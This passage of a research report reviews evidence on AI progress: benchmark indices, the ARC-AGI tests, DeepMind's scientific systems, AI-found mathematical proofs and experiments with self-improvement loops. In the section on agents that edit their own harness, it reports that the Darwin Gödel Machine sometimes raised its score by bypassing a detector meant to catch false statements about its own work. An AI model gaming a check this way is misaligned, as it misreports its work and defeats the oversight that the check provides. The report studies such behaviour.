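Only controlled training experiments can separate these causes, no matter how many finished models a correlation includes. The index is still useful for predicting roughly how a model will do on another benchmark of the same general kind.

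### Profiles that one number hides

Two models with the same index score can have quite different strengths. Greg Burnham analysed Epoch AI's data and found a second component, which he called "Claudiness" because strong programming with weak vision and mathematics is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw signs of it in individual tests. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

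The leading models of late 2026 are uneven too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, it scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of professional work but judged it bad at software engineering, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

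Improvement can be uneven within a single kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on long office tasks overall but presented its results less well.

These benchmarks also omit much of what people would count as general ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two models at the top of its index. In an earlier round, the models did best on well-defined tasks such as data analysis and worst when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because they are easier to score.

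An index of this kind also measures little of what narrow systems can do. A highly specialised model can score poorly despite being excellent in its field, and a program such as AlphaFold could not take most of the tests.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that a system could not do well through practice alone. Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers helps little. The organisers keep some puzzles hidden for testing.

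| Version | Released | What is new | Early scores | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few examples | GPT-3: 0% | o3: 75.7% to 87.5%, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Several interacting rules, or rules that depend on context | Reasoning models: low single digits | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | Leading models: under 1% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9%, September 2026 |

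For five years, no AI system did well on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, first estimated the cost of the 75.7% result at about $20 a puzzle and later raised that to $200. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think could score 96% on the same version for about $7 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles of the earlier version but made the reasoning harder for machines, though at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Less than a year after the benchmark's release, Gemini scored 84.6% at about $14 a puzzle.

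ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with short games. A player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. This brings the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. OpenAI reported the 99.9% score about six months after the games came out.

On an optimistic reading, these results show that models can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, which is what the tests were designed to measure. A model cannot look up a hidden rule, and a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means that it completed the games in about as few actions as people needed. The same models can also write software and answer questions, whereas the best early ARC programs could only solve ARC tasks.

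A more sceptical reading is that developers learned to prepare models for each format. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. Developers can also generate many similar puzzles for training, because all the puzzles draw on a few basic ideas. In Chollet's terms, the developers were familiar with the type of puzzle even though the hidden puzzles were new to the system. ARC-AGI-3's scoring counts actions during the test but does not adjust for how much training came before it.

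The sceptical reading explains the early scores better. A broad ability to infer rules should have carried over from the first version of ARC-AGI to the second, which uses the same kind of grid, but o3 did well on the first and scored only about 3% on the second. The pace of progress gives more support to the optimistic reading. The interval shrank from five years to eleven months and then to about six, although developers were also spending far more by then. A cleaner test would give a finished model a kind of puzzle that its developers had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test for the models available when it appeared, and they scored less than 1%.

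## The record on scientific and medical problems

Benchmarks and puzzles are proxies for the work that developers hope AI will do. In 2016, DeepMind hoped that AlphaGo's methods would one day help with some of that work, on climate and disease. A decade later, it is possible to check whether they have.

In each case, the work may have been done by a general system with many other uses, a general-purpose method retrained for the problem, or a system designed specifically for it. Success with a retrained method is enough to fulfil DeepMind's prediction as worded, but only success with a general system could be evidence of transfer.

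### Game-playing methods in other jobs

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned an old mathematical problem into a game for AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero. The problem is to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) using as few ordinary multiplications as possible. The school method needs eight for a pair of 2×2 matrices, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because one can cut each matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as numbers, and repeat. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, ten rounds leave (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, of the multiplications.

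In AlphaTensor's game, the position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the part of the calculation still to do. Each move subtracts a simple array that stands for one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice, though it works only in an arithmetic with just 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind also trained AlphaTensor to find algorithms that ran fast on two particular chips. ActuIA reported that these multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual algorithms.

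DeepMind (2022) adapted AlphaZero to this problem by adding a network design with built-in assumptions about the problem, a procedure for making artificial training examples, and techniques that exploit the problem's symmetries. AlphaTensor cut the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 98 to 96, and within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95. DeepMind's later AlphaEvolve, which uses language models, improved the 4×4 case for ordinary numbers.

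AlphaDev applied the same approach to sorting. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) had it build a program one machine instruction at a time, with a reward for correct output and speed. It sorted three items in 17 instructions, where the best human version took 18, and five items in 42 instead of 46. The new routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them. Neri (2023) soon published a better three-item routine in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos also got GPT-4, a general language model, to find the instruction that AlphaDev had removed from the three-item routine, though this is easier once it is known that an instruction can be removed.

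In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) applied MuZero to video compression, where an encoder must choose how finely to record each frame without exceeding a file size limit. They scored each attempt as a win if it beat the program's recent results on that video and as a loss otherwise. The files in their tests were about 6% smaller at the same quality. When DeepMind ran the program on part of YouTube's traffic, the average saving was 4%.

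These gains are real but modest, and all of them are in computing, where a program can score an attempt immediately. The nearest cases to climate are the rain forecasts and fusion control that DeepMind presented in 2021. Britain's Met Office worked on the rain forecasts, and physicists in Lausanne worked on the fusion controller, which adjusts the plasma 10,000 times a second. Kavukcuoglu credited these specialists and wrote that AI researchers cannot make significant progress on real-world problems without experts in the field.

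### Systems designed around one problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a type of neural network that was standard for processing images. It won CASP, the main contest for predicting protein shapes, with a typical score of about 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind then redesigned the system, and in 2020 the new version scored 87 in that category.

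Most of the new design makes sense only for proteins, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*:

- The system starts by collecting related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
- It keeps an estimate of the relationship between every pair of amino acids and updates the pairs in groups of three, because the distances among three points must form a possible triangle.
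- A final part treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and moves the pieces through space, so that turning the whole protein round makes no difference to the answer.

AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. It depended on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades and placed in a public database.

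Some of this specialised design later proved unnecessary. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, relies less on data about related proteins and replaces the rigid pieces with a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. It also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drugs. How much of a system is purpose-built rather than reused can therefore change as researchers learn which parts matter.

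Weather models have a similar history. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presented GraphCast, which uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, then repeats this step to forecast ten days ahead. Its network passes information between points on a mesh wrapped around the globe, with long links for distant influences and short ones for local detail. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and took under a minute on one chip. But it was trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather, which European forecasters had produced by combining observations with a physics-based model.

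Forecasting next week's weather is also a different problem from projecting the climate of 2080, when conditions may fall outside anything on record. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) gives some reason for caution, since the physics-based model still beat GraphCast and similar systems on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

The best evidence in medicine comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. A commercial program made for mammograms gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the program's marks to help them. This method detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists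 without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier interim results showed a 44% reduction in reading work.

Random assignment makes this trial far stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The trial shows that radiologists using the program do better than radiologists alone, but it did not test the program by itself. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. It would take a much longer trial to find out whether fewer women die.

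Purpose-built systems have made most of the progress on the two problems DeepMind named in 2016, while general language models have had their greatest successes in mathematics.

### Proofs and calculations by general language models

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Six months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and specifies where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

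Alpöge contributed a good deal: he had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a case where they might apply. He wrote in the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The project took about six weeks. Its timeline begins with a mathematical device from a set of AI results that OpenAI published on 6 October.

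The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, so someone must also check that the statement is the right one. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe how they checked both the statement and the proof within a day. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the version of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, which experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

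Understanding the proof is taking longer. On 25 November, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which also passed every check, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. But Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still takes thirteen hypotheses from the Lean version without proving them.

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 372 results, and the company said that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium product. People contributed much less to these proofs than Alpöge did to his, although they had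 posed the problems and written the literature the model drew on.

One of the 372 is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Computers can quickly find fairly good answers to many optimisation problems, such as dividing a network to cut as many links as possible. The conjecture implies that finding even slightly better answers is NP-hard, which computer scientists generally take to mean that no fast method exists. The theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper horribly written but said it introduces a completely new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy. She called it "some alien craziness", as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. Her reaction is good evidence that the model did more than combine known techniques.

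OpenAI's models later proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

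*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic test, made up of 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists. Each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found the errors were in the experts' solutions.

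One problem concerns a black hole in a four-dimensional universe, and a published paper covers the five-dimensional case. Two weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them correctly, which requires understanding as well as memory. Astra also solved 46 problems without web search, so it must have memorised much of the literature. Each model attempted the set only once, and some of the experts had used AI to work out their answers, so differences of a few problems mean little.

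Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. They had seen no major breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI agent working alone. They point out that physicists reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in a project, after building a theory and finding a good question. In their experience, current agents choose dull questions and are slow to change direction when a problem proves too hard.

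### Why mathematics came first

AI systems make progress fastest where they can find out quickly whether they are right. The time this takes differs enormously between fields.

| Result | What settles whether it is right | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A method for multiplying small matrices | Expanding the formulas | Under a second |
| The Riemann hypothesis proof | Lean and independent checkers | About a day |
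| A ten-day weather forecast | Measurements of the weather | Ten days |
| A predicted protein structure | A laboratory experiment | Often months |
| A new way of screening for cancer | Cancers found before the next screening | About two years |
| A new drug | Large clinical trials | Several years |
| A climate projection for 2080 | The climate in 2080 | Decades |

Language models have also made the proof verifier Lean much easier to use. Translating a long proof into Lean used to take experts years. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

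Speed of checking is only part of the explanation, since AlphaFold and GraphCast succeeded from the middle of the table. Both had a large stock of past answers to learn from, AlphaFold in known protein structures and GraphCast in decades of weather records. Drug development has neither fast checking nor a large stock of past answers. Researchers know the effects of relatively few compounds in sick people, and each new answer is slow and expensive to obtain.

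Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a protein to target in a disease that scars the lungs and then to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks the protein. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out on average 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the highest-dose group had only 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

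Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Tests in people began in earnest in 2022, so testing would take seven or eight years, several times as long as the 18 months of design work. A better AI designer could shorten the design work or propose a drug more likely to work, but patients would still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it helps.

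Observers disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will extend to other fields. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Williams suggests that the ability may extend little further than mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views fit the record so far. They differ over problems that, unlike proofs and well-posed calculations, people can test only slowly or in part.

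### General and specialised systems on the same problem

Mathematics contests allow a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems together solved four of the six, taking up to three days on some. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of six new problems, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The general model solved more problems with less help and in less time, although the problems differed and it had the benefit of another year of progress.

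On matrix multiplication, OpenAI's general model has a far better theoretical result than AlphaTensor. One of the company's October results is a method whose work grows as n^(9/4) for matrices of width n. Doubling the width multiplies the work by 8 with the school method, 7 with Strassen's, about 6.9 with AlphaTensor's 47-step scheme and about 4.8 with OpenAI's. In November the company released a further proof, partly checked by computer, that no lower exponent is possible, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. However, AlphaTensor searched for good methods at small, fixed sizes, and the exponent describes only how work grows as matrices get very large. Methods with record exponents have usually been too slow for the sizes people use in practice.

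On proteins, the more specialised design remained more accurate. ESMFold, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, starts from a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids, much as other models fill in missing words. It skips AlphaFold's search for related proteins, which can make it up to 60 times faster. On proteins from the 2020 CASP contest, its average score was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.85 for AlphaFold. This comparison supports the prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues that specialists will do better on proteins, though ESMFold is itself a protein model and borrows part of AlphaFold's design.

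Weather forecasting is the clearest case of useful transfer, though within one broad field. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2025), Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues trained a single network, Aurora, on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data. They then fine-tuned copies of it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, the paths of tropical cyclones and detailed local weather. Aurora outperformed operational systems on most measures in all four tasks, and adding more varied data to the first stage of training improved its forecasts. Transfer between these tasks is what one would expect from the theory, because they all involve the same atmosphere and oceans.

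### The failures that nobody publishes

Successes are more likely to become public than failures, so case reports cannot establish how often AI succeeds. The 372 results would imply a much higher success rate if OpenAI's model had tried 400 problems than if it had tried 40,000. OpenAI published statistics on the number of attempts alongside the proofs. Anthropic has described an earlier, failed attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, but the public probably heard about it because it produced a new partial result.

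Case reports also do not show what would have happened without AI. Three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own while rumours of the Unique Games proof were circulating, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a different approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he said his 940-page manuscript was far from ready. AI may have brought some of these results forward by decades and others by months.

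It is also unclear how much transfer contributed to the successes of general models, because developers train these models intensively on mathematics as well as on a vast range of other text. No company has published a comparison with a similarly expensive model trained on mathematics alone.

Choosing the problems in advance solves the first of these difficulties. Chandra and colleagues chose their 50 questions without rejecting those that AI could solve, and they counted every failure. Similarly, companies generally have to register large medical trials before starting them, so if rentosertib fails its Phase 3 trial, the failure should be as visible as a success would be.

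## Experiments in which a system improves itself

Researchers test the fourth premise of the argument, that a general system keeps improving itself, by building self-improvement loops, because success on outside problems does not test it. In nearly all of these loops, the improver proposes a change, the system tries it on a set of tasks, a verifier scores the results, and the next round starts from whatever scored well enough to keep.

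In these experiments, people still choose the starting model, the verifier, the rule for what to keep and the computing budget. The experiments differ mainly in what the system changes, which may be the training data, the model's parameters, the harness, written notes, or the software that trains the next model.

Chen and colleagues use the term "bounded self-refinement" for loops that improve a system against a fixed outside measure. An open-ended loop would also change the measure or the process that produces the improvements. Nearly all the papers they survey are about bounded self-refinement.

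### Models that train on their own answers

STaR, which researchers at Stanford and Google published in 2022, was an early self-improvement loop for language models. The model wrote out its reasoning on a set of questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer. When it failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge that were not used in training, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%.

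卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) points out in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese-language review of such loops, that people had written both the questions and the answers. The check also let some bad reasoning pass, since a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time.

In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a language model using its own grades instead of an answer key. The "self-rewarding" model started with a few thousand examples written by people. It then wrote several answers to each request, graded them, and learned to prefer the ones it had graded highest. Over three rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a separate test rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its grading also agreed slightly more often with human rankings after each round. But the win rates may overstate the improvement, because the answers also grew much longer and the language model that judged the test tended to favour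 long answers.

### RoboCat's practice loop

RoboCat, which DeepMind presented in June 2023, controls robot arms. A user gives it a picture of the finished job, such as an apple in a bowl, and it tries to bring that about. Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023), the public announcement, describes how the system learns a new task:

1. People steer a robot arm through the task 100 to 1,000 times.
2. DeepMind fine-tunes RoboCat on these demonstrations, which produces a specialist in the task.
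3. The specialist practises about 10,000 times.
4. The demonstrations and the practice attempts join RoboCat's training data.
5. DeepMind trains a new RoboCat on the enlarged collection.

A robot that practises unattended needs a way to recognise success and a way to reset the scene afterwards. In *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), people marked the moment of success in recorded attempts, and a network learned from these marks to judge new ones. To reset the scene, the robot used tasks that undo each other, such as putting a gear on a peg and taking it off. Failed attempts were also useful, because a recording of the robot dropping an apple beside a bowl still shows how to put an apple there.

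According to the announcement, the initial RoboCat succeeded 36% of the time on previously unseen tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and the final version 74%. The initial version is almost certainly the model that the paper calls RoboCat-lim. The paper compares RoboCat-lim with the final version on putting fruit into a bowl and taking it out, and the final version's success rates on these tasks after 500 demonstrations, 84% and 64%, average to the announcement's 74%.

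The two models differed in much more than self-made data. RoboCat-lim had trained only on stacking and building tasks, mostly in simulation, and had never used a real arm of the type in the fruit test. The final version had practised with that arm at length. It had also learned to lift peaches and strawberries, two of the three fruits in the test. Adding up the paper's counts of attempts gives a sense of proportion:

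| Data that only the final version had | Attempts |
|---|---|
| People handling gears in simulation | 707,328 |
| People handling gears with real robots | 72,302 |
| People demonstrating the 11 self-improvement tasks | 31,819 |
| RoboCat's own practice at those 11 tasks | 112,295 |

RoboCat's own practice made up about 12% of these additions to the training data, and only a third of those attempts succeeded. The true share is lower, because the 12% figure leaves out simulated building tasks that DeepMind withheld from RoboCat-lim but used to train the final version. Google DeepMind attributed the improvement to the system's "growing breadth of experience". The rise from 36% to 74% is therefore good evidence of transfer between related robot tasks, but it cannot show how much the self-improvement loop contributed.

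A smaller experiment does isolate the effect of the loop. Bousmalis and colleagues trained two models of 364 million parameters on the same building tasks, plus 500 demonstrations of each of four new tasks. One model also received practice data that RoboCat specialists had generated on those four tasks, and it did better on all four. This is a fair test of whether practice data add something to demonstrations, but it does not show whether they help with tasks the specialists had not practised, because the models were tested on the same four tasks.

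DeepMind completed one round of the cycle, and people decided when data collection started and stopped. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, by a roboticist at the company 1X, praises the scale of the work but notes that it lacks a comparison with networks trained from scratch on 1,000 demonstrations of a single task. The roboticist also suspects that another laboratory would get different results if it changed something as minor as the size of the bin.

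SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, runs a similar cycle in video games with less human help. The agent is built on Gemini and follows instructions in three-dimensional worlds. It first learns from recordings of people playing, then moves to games not in the recordings. Gemini sets tasks in these games and scores the agent's attempts, which become training data for the next version. DeepMind reported that later versions managed tasks that earlier ones had failed, without new demonstrations. Because Gemini does the scoring, the agent can learn at this stage only what Gemini can recognise as success.

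### Systems that set their own problems

The model in Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, invents its own exercises and needs no collection of questions from people. All of the exercises concern short computer programs. Each one is built from a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i), with one of the three missing:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
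- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

The same model plays both proposer and solver. The computer runs each proposed program, which weeds out broken ones and supplies the correct answer. The solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

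reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 if the solver gets a problem right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. Impossible and trivial problems bring no reward, so the proposer does best by inventing problems that the solver can only just solve.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks that had supplied none of the training problems. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only on code. Models that other teams had trained on code written by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. As in the experiments with random rewards, though, part of the two models' gains may be existing ability that became easier to use.

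R-Zero, from 2025, extends the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, which a computer cannot simply run. Two copies of one model take turns to train, one as a challenger that writes problems and the other as a solver. The solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that label. For a share p of attempts that agree, the reward is

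1 − 2·|p − ½|.

A problem on which the solver always gives the same answer earns 0, and one on which it splits evenly earns 1.

卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning, but that the model's performance fell back after several rounds. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's labels had been falling, from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% in three rounds as the question-writer grew stronger.

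R-Zero's reward helps to explain the decline. It steers the challenger towards problems on which the solver's attempts disagree, where a majority vote is least reliable. Absolute Zero also favours hard problems, but running the program gives the right answer however hard the problem is.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes EasyRL, a system whose own labels improved steadily over three rounds, even as the problems became harder. EasyRL starts from a small set of easy problems with human answers, then labels harder problems itself and selects which of them to train on. With human answers for just 10% of the data, it outscored ordinary reinforcement learning that used human answers for all of it. A small amount of reliable outside information at the start seems to have made a large difference.

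### A model that rewrites its own parameters

In the loops above, people decide how the model will learn from the data it generates. SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets the model make part of that decision. Given a new passage of text, the model writes notes on it, and in some experiments it also chooses training settings such as the learning rate. Fine-tuning on the notes changes the model's parameters. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write notes that lead to good answers.

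After two rounds of this reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. About half of the gain came from notes the model wrote before this training, which already raised accuracy to 39.7%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a far larger model, gave 46.3%. SEAL comes closer to recursion than most data loops because the model gets better at writing notes, which is a step in its own learning. However, people wrote the outer procedure that rewards good notes, and the model did not change it.

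Two problems limit how long such a loop can run. First, scoring a single set of notes takes a lot of computation because it requires a complete fine-tuning run followed by a test. Second, each update can damage what the model learned from earlier ones. When SEAL was trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages declined. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, its developers advise keeping facts in an external store and changing the parameters only for lessons that should affect the model's behaviour over the long term.

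### Agents that edit their own harness

Changing a harness takes much less compute than retraining a model, and since a harness is code, a coding agent can edit its own. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. The agent reads logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version still works, it joins the archive even when it scores lower than its parent, so a mediocre version can become the ancestor of a good one.

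The underlying language model stayed the same throughout. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful additions included better editing tools and a routine in which the agent writes several solutions and compares them. Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmarks to select agents and to report the gains, but they also found that the new features helped with other models and tasks. In one experiment that rewarded the system for making fewer false statements about its own work, it sometimes raised its score by bypassing the detector.

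The researchers argue that a better coding agent must also be better at improving itself, because self-modification is a coding task. To test this, they ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 gives its final score as 39.0%, so the version with a fixed improver gained 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference suggests that the later agents were better improvers, but the two runs soon had different agents to improve. A swap test would have given both improvers the same starting agent.

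Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, ran a similar experiment on machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed dollar budget to improve code for a set of tasks, such as training a more accurate model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. Each version is graded on data that the research agent never sees, and the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far.

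Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The starting agent was deliberately stripped down, so about three-fifths of the rise brought it level with the engineers' agent. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The accepted changes resemble what a good engineer might try:

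- **Search.** The original agent kept refining its best solution. The final one divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution.
- **Memory.** The original agent reread the full history at every step. The final one reads a short summary, which made its prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments.
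- **Robustness.** One task's scoring script crashed completely if a single test case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Some of the rise in the grade may therefore reflect better scoring and not better research. Another addition, meant to avoid picking solutions that had merely been lucky, never changed a single choice.

The final agent was also tested on four held-out benchmarks, which give stronger evidence than the grade alone. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any of the selection tasks. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere. Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often the agents produced speed-ups that looked good in an isolated test but disappeared in real use. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop had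 not selected for a lower rate.

By this report's definition, the eight-day run was not recursive, because the engineers' agent did all of the rewriting. In a separate experiment, the step-47 agent did the rewriting instead. It and the engineers' agent each made three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 in the step-47 agent's runs and 0.782 in the engineers' agent's runs. The step-47 agent's runs got near their final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent made only three runs. More runs would have cost too much.

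There may also be a ceiling on the agent's grade. In the original run, the 52 steps after step 47 led to a grade of 0.778, so three sets of attempts by two different improvers to improve the same agent finished within 0.004 of each other on average. The limit may come from the tasks or from the fixed language model that runs the research agent, and a better improver would not remove either limit.

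### Agents that write themselves notes

In *Recursa*, an Alibaba project, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) left even the harness unchanged and had a model build up a store of instructions, skills and memories while it worked through tasks from an imaginary law firm with 9,288 files. The system first reads the files and sets itself practice questions. Copies of the model then attempt 150 training tasks, work out why they failed and revise the store. They keep a revision only if it fixes some failures without causing new ones.

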